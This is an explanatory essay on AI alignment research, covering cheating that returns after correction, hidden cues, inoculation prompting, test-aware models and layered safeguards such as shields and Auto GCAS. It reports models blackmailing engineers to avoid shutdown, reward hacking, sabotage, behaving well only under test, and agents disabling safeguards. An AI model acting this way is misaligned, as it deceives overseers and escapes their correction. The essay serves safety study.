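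He and colleagues tested whether the cheating would return by training the corrected models further, either on the original cheating data or on unrelated reasoning problems. The correction from ordinary fine-tuning often did not last. The effects of recovery training lasted longest in most settings, with the clearest advantage on a model that misbehaved without a specific trigger. In the smaller model trained to follow hints, however, the effects of supervised fine-tuning lasted better when the model was trained again on a large amount of cheating data. These are some of the best results for removing a known behaviour, but the method needs recorded examples of that behaviour.

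### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Models can also develop something like a backdoor without anyone planting it. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving dangerous medical advice, lying and praising Nazis. This spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on harmless data removes learned misbehaviour. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to a standard set of eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When told in a system prompt to write its answers in a coding template, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often, and most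 of these were to two of the questions. The later training had removed most of the misbehaviour, but anyone who ran only the standard test would have thought it had removed all of it.

Mixing the two kinds of data in a single round of training worked much worse. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o looked safe on the standard questions, where fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned with the coding template. This may be because a model trained on good and bad examples together fits both by learning when each applies, whereas nothing keeps reinforcing the bad behaviour when the good examples come last. Real training is often closer to the mixed case, since tasks with undiscovered loopholes may run alongside safety training.

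The cue does not have to be technical. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Broad testing may miss a cue like this. Suppose that one test prompt in 1,000 contains the cue, and that the model misbehaves on 22.3% of prompts that do. The chance that 1,000 random test prompts reveal nothing is

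$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.223)^{1000} \approx 80\%.$$

A product that puts the cue in every prompt would meet the problem on its first day.

### Misalignment that grew out of reward hacking

Insecure code and poisonous recipes are artificial training data. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of models that learned to cheat in a realistic reinforcement learning setup. Dubiński and colleagues recount that these models also became misaligned in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

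This is better evidence than *Sleeper Agents* of what happens in practice, because nobody had planted a trigger. The model behaved well in the settings that the safety training covered and badly outside them. This is also strong evidence that the training patched the model rather than repairing it, since a repaired model would not have needed separate correction for each setting.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its Claude 4 models, some of which blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They tried a simple change, adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the chat tasks used for safety training. Although the model never needed the tools and the users' requests stayed the same, its behaviour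 in the fictional scenarios improved slightly faster.

MacDiarmid and colleagues got a larger effect by changing the prompts in the training that taught the model to cheat. They told the model that cheating was allowed. This method, called inoculation prompting, reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

### Why permission changes what a model learns

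Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a dataset of maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. If developers begin every training prompt with "You always speak in Spanish" and remove that line after training, the model answers in English, but still often in capitals.

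Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. Treat the language as a single yes-or-no choice, to which the model gives probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number that training adjusts. Training on a Spanish answer pushes $z$ up in proportion to

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p.$$

If adding the instruction raises $p$ from 1% to 95%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The model already speaks Spanish when told to, so training with the instruction does little to change how it responds without the instruction.

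The meaning of cheating matters too. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character in general. Rewarding a model for forbidden cheating therefore also strengthens other bad behaviour. Someone a bank hires to pick its locks is not a burglar, and permission to cheat similarly breaks the association with bad character.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programs that passed a visible test by returning a fixed answer. In some runs, the training prompt asked for this kind of program, which made it an "inoculation prompt". Models from these runs cheated less on ordinary prompts and solved more problems correctly than models trained without such a prompt. With two of the four inoculation prompts, they did better than before training, even though every training example was a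 cheat.

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the prompt much less effective. Prompts that more strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, which gives developers a way to choose among them.

Inoculation gives the model nothing to evade, unlike a penalty triggered by a monitor. But the reward still favours the exploit, so the model may still learn to cheat. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking during reinforcement learning. There is stronger evidence that inoculation limits the spread of misalignment than that it stops the cheating.

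Inoculation prompting can also leave behind a trigger for the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that causes GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler in 31% of its answers about its name when a certain formatting instruction is present. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models they analysed made this claim in at most 1% of answers without the prompt, but in close to 100% with it. Some models also made the claim when the prompt gave the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A second inoculation prompt worked better, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

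These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning on text written by another model, which may explain why they went worse than MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues tested two of the differences, using datasets of deliberately wrong trivia answers:

- **Whose answers the model learns from.** With the inoculation prompt restored, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned if it had trained on another model's text, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own.
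- **Whether the training data contains reasoning.** In DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Some of this came from the format alone, since the rate was 6.3% when the researchers kept the format but removed the reasoning.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned from their own attempts and reasoned throughout. When the researchers instead trained on recorded attempts rewritten to include permission, misalignment returned, especially on agentic tests.

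Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of the benefit comes from the prompt's meaning. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke attribute part of it to training with any fixed prompt, which the model learns to treat as the condition for misbehaving. That would account for the triggers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse, and Tan and colleagues got no benefit from a prompt that resembled an effective one but did not mention the fault. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduces the leakage by adding a few clean examples in varied contexts, so that the model also learns when not to misbehave.

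Inoculation can even stop a model from acquiring a backdoor. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs, each with a secret trigger in its prompt, and 6,000 secure ones. A training prompt describing an assistant that turns evil when it sees "an unusual token" largely prevented the trigger from working later. The developers had to suspect that there was a trigger, but they didn't have to know what it was.

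### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct the blackmailing behaviour with several kinds of training data. Their tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first tried training on thousands of similar situations in which the assistant behaved well.

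| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Average misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant discussing its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed an assistant refusing to do almost exactly what the test tempted it to do, yet the effect was slight. Adding reasons helped much more. But when Kutasov and colleagues audited the models in other situations, they found that training on test-like cases had not reduced misalignment, even with the larger dataset.

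In the advice dataset, by contrast, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so nothing in the training resembles an agent deciding whether to blackmail someone. Training on this dataset matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and produced the model that did best overall in the audit. This is better evidence that the model was repaired, because the training could hardly have taught it the test itself.

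Most of this effect came from the quality of the advice, not the subject of the data. Claude had rewritten every answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the starting point. A developer who copied only the idea of training on dilemmas might therefore gain very little.

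Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They reasoned that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it has read about AIs, much of it science fiction. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

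The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was unlikely to undo the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. They also noticed that models agreed with the constitution more closely when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. A model that had fully adopted the constitution would presumably give the same answer to both questions.

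### Models that recognize the test

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the test-like situations. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Like the lessons proposed for AIXI, the training covered the dangers its designers had thought of.

Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests was also misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes it largely to the model having become better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted the direction in its internal activations that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate may have been higher, since this only partly removed the awareness. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas may have helped the model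 recognize when a dilemma is artificial, though nobody seems to have established this.

Recognizing a test is a very general trigger. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test has the same structure as a sleeper agent, and its developers can't solve the problem by writing more tests of the same sort. The problem also affects 2025 work by OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, which trained models against covert behaviour. A fall in covert acts during testing might come from greater honesty or from better recognition of tests. To tell which, researchers have to measure or suppress the model's recognition of tests, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

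### How far broad training carries over

Other attempts to shape a model's character through documents have been less encouraging. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used a fictional job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice.

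When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which profit took priority. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so the documents had a more lasting effect on its statements than on its behavior.

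A similarly small share of bad examples caused the widespread cheating in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles. Tasks with loopholes that developers haven't discovered could have the same effect as the 164 examples.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning. The documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, so their effect generalized, but compliance was still far from reliable. In a third model, without written reasoning, replacing imitation with reinforcement learning shrank the documents' advantage from 34 percentage points to 8.

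These results conflict less with *Teaching Claude Why* than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues followed the documents with training that agreed with them, and Baines and colleagues also found that documents helped most in that case. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may differ from those of leading AI companies, but OpenAI also got a negative result. In its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, models trained on documents about aligned AIs did not score substantially differently on realistic chat and agentic tests from models trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

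Narrow training sometimes carries over further than its critics expect. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) fine-tuned a model on answers that followed a constitution but left out whole categories of harmful request, and the model became safer in those categories too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop corrective training for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In each case, the training and the tests concerned the same named failure. This is evidence that training against deception can reduce deception in new settings, but weaker evidence that it would prevent failures nobody has named.

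Developers would like to know in advance how far a correction will carry over to other behaviour. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic increasingly relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly because it needs to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team now investigates such incidents by examining what happened inside the model when it acted. That may reveal which cue or part of the training was responsible, which developers need to know to correct more than the behaviour they happened to see.

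## Independent safeguards and layers of defence

Corrective training tries to change the model itself, but engineers who can't make a component trustworthy often leave it as it is and add a simpler one that takes over when danger is near. Some of these safeguards come with proofs that hold however badly the untrusted component behaves, which makes them the strongest case for relying on a safeguard added to a flawed design.

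### A simple controller behind a complex one

Suppose a program has to sort lists, and its fast new sorting routine may contain bugs. The program gives the routine a copy of each list, then checks that the output is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails or the routine takes too long, the program sorts the original with a slow method that is simple enough for engineers to prove correct. The result is always right, and a bug in the new routine can only slow the program down.

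A 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha explains a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, for systems that control machines. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as switching between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one, to get the features of the first and the safety of the second. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the broader term run-time assurance. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes each command. A monitor checks whether the command is safe, and a backup controller takes over if it isn't.

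The monitor has to act before the danger becomes unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it is certain to. If the car can brake at a rate $a$ and the wall is a distance $d$ away, it can stop in time only if its speed satisfies

$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}.$$

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 100 metres from a speed of up to 40 metres per second, and within 25 metres from up to 20 metres per second. Before passing on a command, the monitor predicts the position and speed that would result. If the car could still stop in time from there, the monitor passes on the command. Otherwise, it applies the brakes. A car that starts out able to stop in time therefore always remains able to do so.

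The proof covers only the brakes, the wall and the monitor, so it does not become harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they replace that controller. For systems too complicated for a formula, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as a holding circle for an aircraft. Even the program that plans the backup manoeuvre can be untrusted if the monitor checks each plan and keeps the last one that passed.

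Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance is meant to increase confidence in a system, and that designers still need some confidence in the primary controller. Arbital says much the same about safeguards for AI.

### Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground under their pilots' control 34 times, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots may be distracted or disoriented, or may lose consciousness in a hard turn.

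The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service in late 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

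Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground-collision deaths. Both organizations helped develop the system, and neither count includes crashes it failed to prevent, so the individual rescues are better evidence than the 98% estimate.

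Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm that pulled the aircraft up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore needed the system to act very late. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded from this that an intervention would not annoy pilots if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

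The system also does nothing during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when equipment it relies on has failed. This is because pulling up in those situations could be dangerous too.

### Shields for learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns partly by trying things, including dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a program called a shield between the agent and its environment. The designers supply a simplified model of what the environment might do and a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds".

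In one example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The designers' model tracks the level to within a litre, so the shield keeps it between 1 and 99 litres. In the worst case,

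$$93 + 3 \times 2 = 99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4 - 3 \times 1 = 1.$$

The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres or closing it below 4. An algorithm computes these limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment and finding every situation from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

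A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. With replacement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The shield blocks unsafe actions without changing the agent's preferences.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification if the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Neither proof assumes anything about the agent's motives or intelligence. An agent with a stronger search therefore can't get past the shield to a state that the specification forbids, although it may find ways to cause harm that the specification leaves out.

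In the tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. An unshielded simulated car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In a gridworld with bombs, an agent that received large penalties for unsafe moves never reached the highest reward, but a shielded agent did.

The shield's guarantee depends on the assumption about the environment. If a pressure surge raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The proof would still hold, because the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent. The designers could allow for an inflow of 3 litres per second, but the shield would then have to block opening the valve whenever the level was above 90 litres. A more cautious model makes the guarantee more reliable but leaves the agent less freedom.

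Researchers are still working on such guarantees. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) covers shields that adapt, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers probabilistic guarantees, which suit environments where designers can't rule out every accident.

### Whether open-ended agents meet the conditions

Collision avoidance and shielding work when designers can write down the unsafe states, the safeguard has its own adequate model of the situation, a safe fallback exists, and the part being controlled can't alter the safeguard. An agent that uses a computer to do whatever people ask meets these conditions for only some of its work.

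Designers can easily specify which water levels are unsafe, but it is very hard to specify harms such as misleading a customer. They can still block particular acts, such as deleting a database or paying out more than a set amount. Even if these limits never fail, they can leave the agent a nearest unblocked strategy, such as overwriting every record with blanks when it can't delete the database.

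The safeguard's model can be much simpler than the agent if the danger is simple. Auto GCAS needs a model of terrain and flight, but not of why the pilot is diving. A safeguard for a coding agent would have to predict what a new program will do, and no general procedure can do this for every program. Designers can train a monitor instead, but further training may lead the agent to exploit the monitor's systematic errors. The agent may also have more information about the situation than the safeguard does, whereas pilots don't know about mountains missing from Auto GCAS's map.

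Many computer tasks do have a safe fallback. A coding agent, for example, can restore the last saved version. But nobody can recall an email once someone has read it, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave both the old and new systems unusable. As with the car, the safeguard has to act while the fallback still exists. It could stop the agent from deleting the old records until someone has checked the new ones, for instance.

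Auto GCAS doesn't strictly meet the condition about alteration, because pilots can switch it off. This causes little trouble because pilots don't want to hit the ground, and an unconscious pilot can't reach the switch. The flight record is strong evidence that a simple safeguard can prevent accidents, but almost none about a controller with a reason to bypass the safeguard. An agent that can edit the software it runs on, as Eurisko's heuristics could before Lenat protected part of the code, could disable a shield in that software. Running the shield on a separate machine would help, though the agent might still persuade someone to change it.

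These safeguards are therefore most useful for limited parts of an agent's work, such as its spending, its access to files or the movements of a robot arm. Enforcing limits there can prevent serious harm even when the agent's objective is badly wrong.

### Layers that fail together

For everything else, developers can combine several weaker safeguards. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of the time if their failures are independent. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures have a cause common to all three. This cause arises 1% of the time and defeats all of them. The rest of the time, each fails independently with a probability of 0.09/0.99, or about 9.1%. The total is

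$$0.01 + 0.99 \times \left(\frac{0.09}{0.99}\right)^3 \approx 1.1\%,$$

about eleven times the figure for independent failures.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the total only to 1.01%. Replacing one of the three with a safeguard that fails 20% of the time but is unaffected by the common cause would reduce it to about 0.36%. A poor safeguard that fails for unrelated reasons can therefore reduce risk more than another good one of the same type.

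As with a penalty, even truly independent layers give less protection against an agent that can try many harmful plans, because only one plan has to get through. Shutting the agent down after its first blocked attempt would largely prevent this.

Dung and Mai examined whether seven methods of aligning AI share failure modes, which are conditions under which a method might fail to provide safety. Four of the seven failure modes they considered were:

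- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training generalizes dangerously to new situations.

| Method | Early deception | Collusion | Hard to judge | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | may fail | holds | may fail | may fail |
| AI feedback based on written principles | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
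| Weaker supervisors training stronger models | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Debate between AIs before a human judge | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Editing a model's internal representations | may fail | holds | holds | may fail |
| People breaking tasks into parts for AIs | inconsistent | inconsistent | holds | may fail |
| An AI that explains and predicts but has no goals | holds | unclear | holds | holds |

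(For the method of breaking tasks into parts, their summary table and their discussion disagree about deception and collusion.)

The first three methods in the table are cheap and fit current training methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than it seems to. The methods in the last two rows have fewer weaknesses but would cost much more or produce less capable systems, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. Dung and Mai think that debate and editing internal representations would complement each other well. Of the seven failure modes, only bad generalization threatens both. But it is still unclear whether debate works in practice or fits with current training.

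They call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on argument rather than measured failure rates. Two methods that share a failure mode may still fail on different occasions, so the table can't provide the correlation the calculation needs. They also left out monitoring and safety tests, which they consider promising additional layers because both work so differently from training.

Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. For instance, if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem, developers could switch to training agents like Thornley's, which have no preference about how long they run.

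Even when adding variety works, each added safeguard takes effort away from the others. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarizes Sha's view that dividing resources among diverse components can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how they fit together. A simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions working matters most. For AI, this favours one well-tested limit on what an agent can do over a collection of mediocre detectors.

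### Penetrate and patch

Computer security experts have long debated safety measures added after the design. In *Testing for security during development*, McGraw (1998) criticized the practice of waiting until software was finished, hiring a team to break into it, and patching the holes they found. Fixing a few holes is reassuring, but it reveals little about how many remain. McGraw wanted developers to analyse security-critical code while writing it, using methods that had already worked for software safety.

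Patching also has practical problems. Computerworld's *Quality software means more secure software* cites a study in which the software engineer Barry Boehm traced about half of software problems to the requirements, at least a quarter to the design, and only a few to the coding. An error in the requirements is much like a conceptual defect, since a program can meet faulty requirements perfectly and still do the wrong thing. Problems also cost far more to fix once people are using the software. Many users never install the patch, while attackers compare it with the old version to find the hole.

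The reply is that deployed systems depend on patching anyway. Nobody knows how to design a large operating system or web browser without security holes, and a company that stopped issuing patches because they don't repair the design would leave its users worse off. McGraw mainly objects to patching as a substitute for careful design, and developers can design carefully and still issue patches.

Patching works fairly well for ordinary software because most break-ins are survivable, many are eventually discovered, and the company can usually still issue an update. An AI agent that cheats on coding tests is a similar case, since its developers can find and close the exploit. The comparison is weaker if an agent hides its failures or resists correction, or if other people have already downloaded the model's weights, and it doesn't hold at all if the first serious failure is irreversible.
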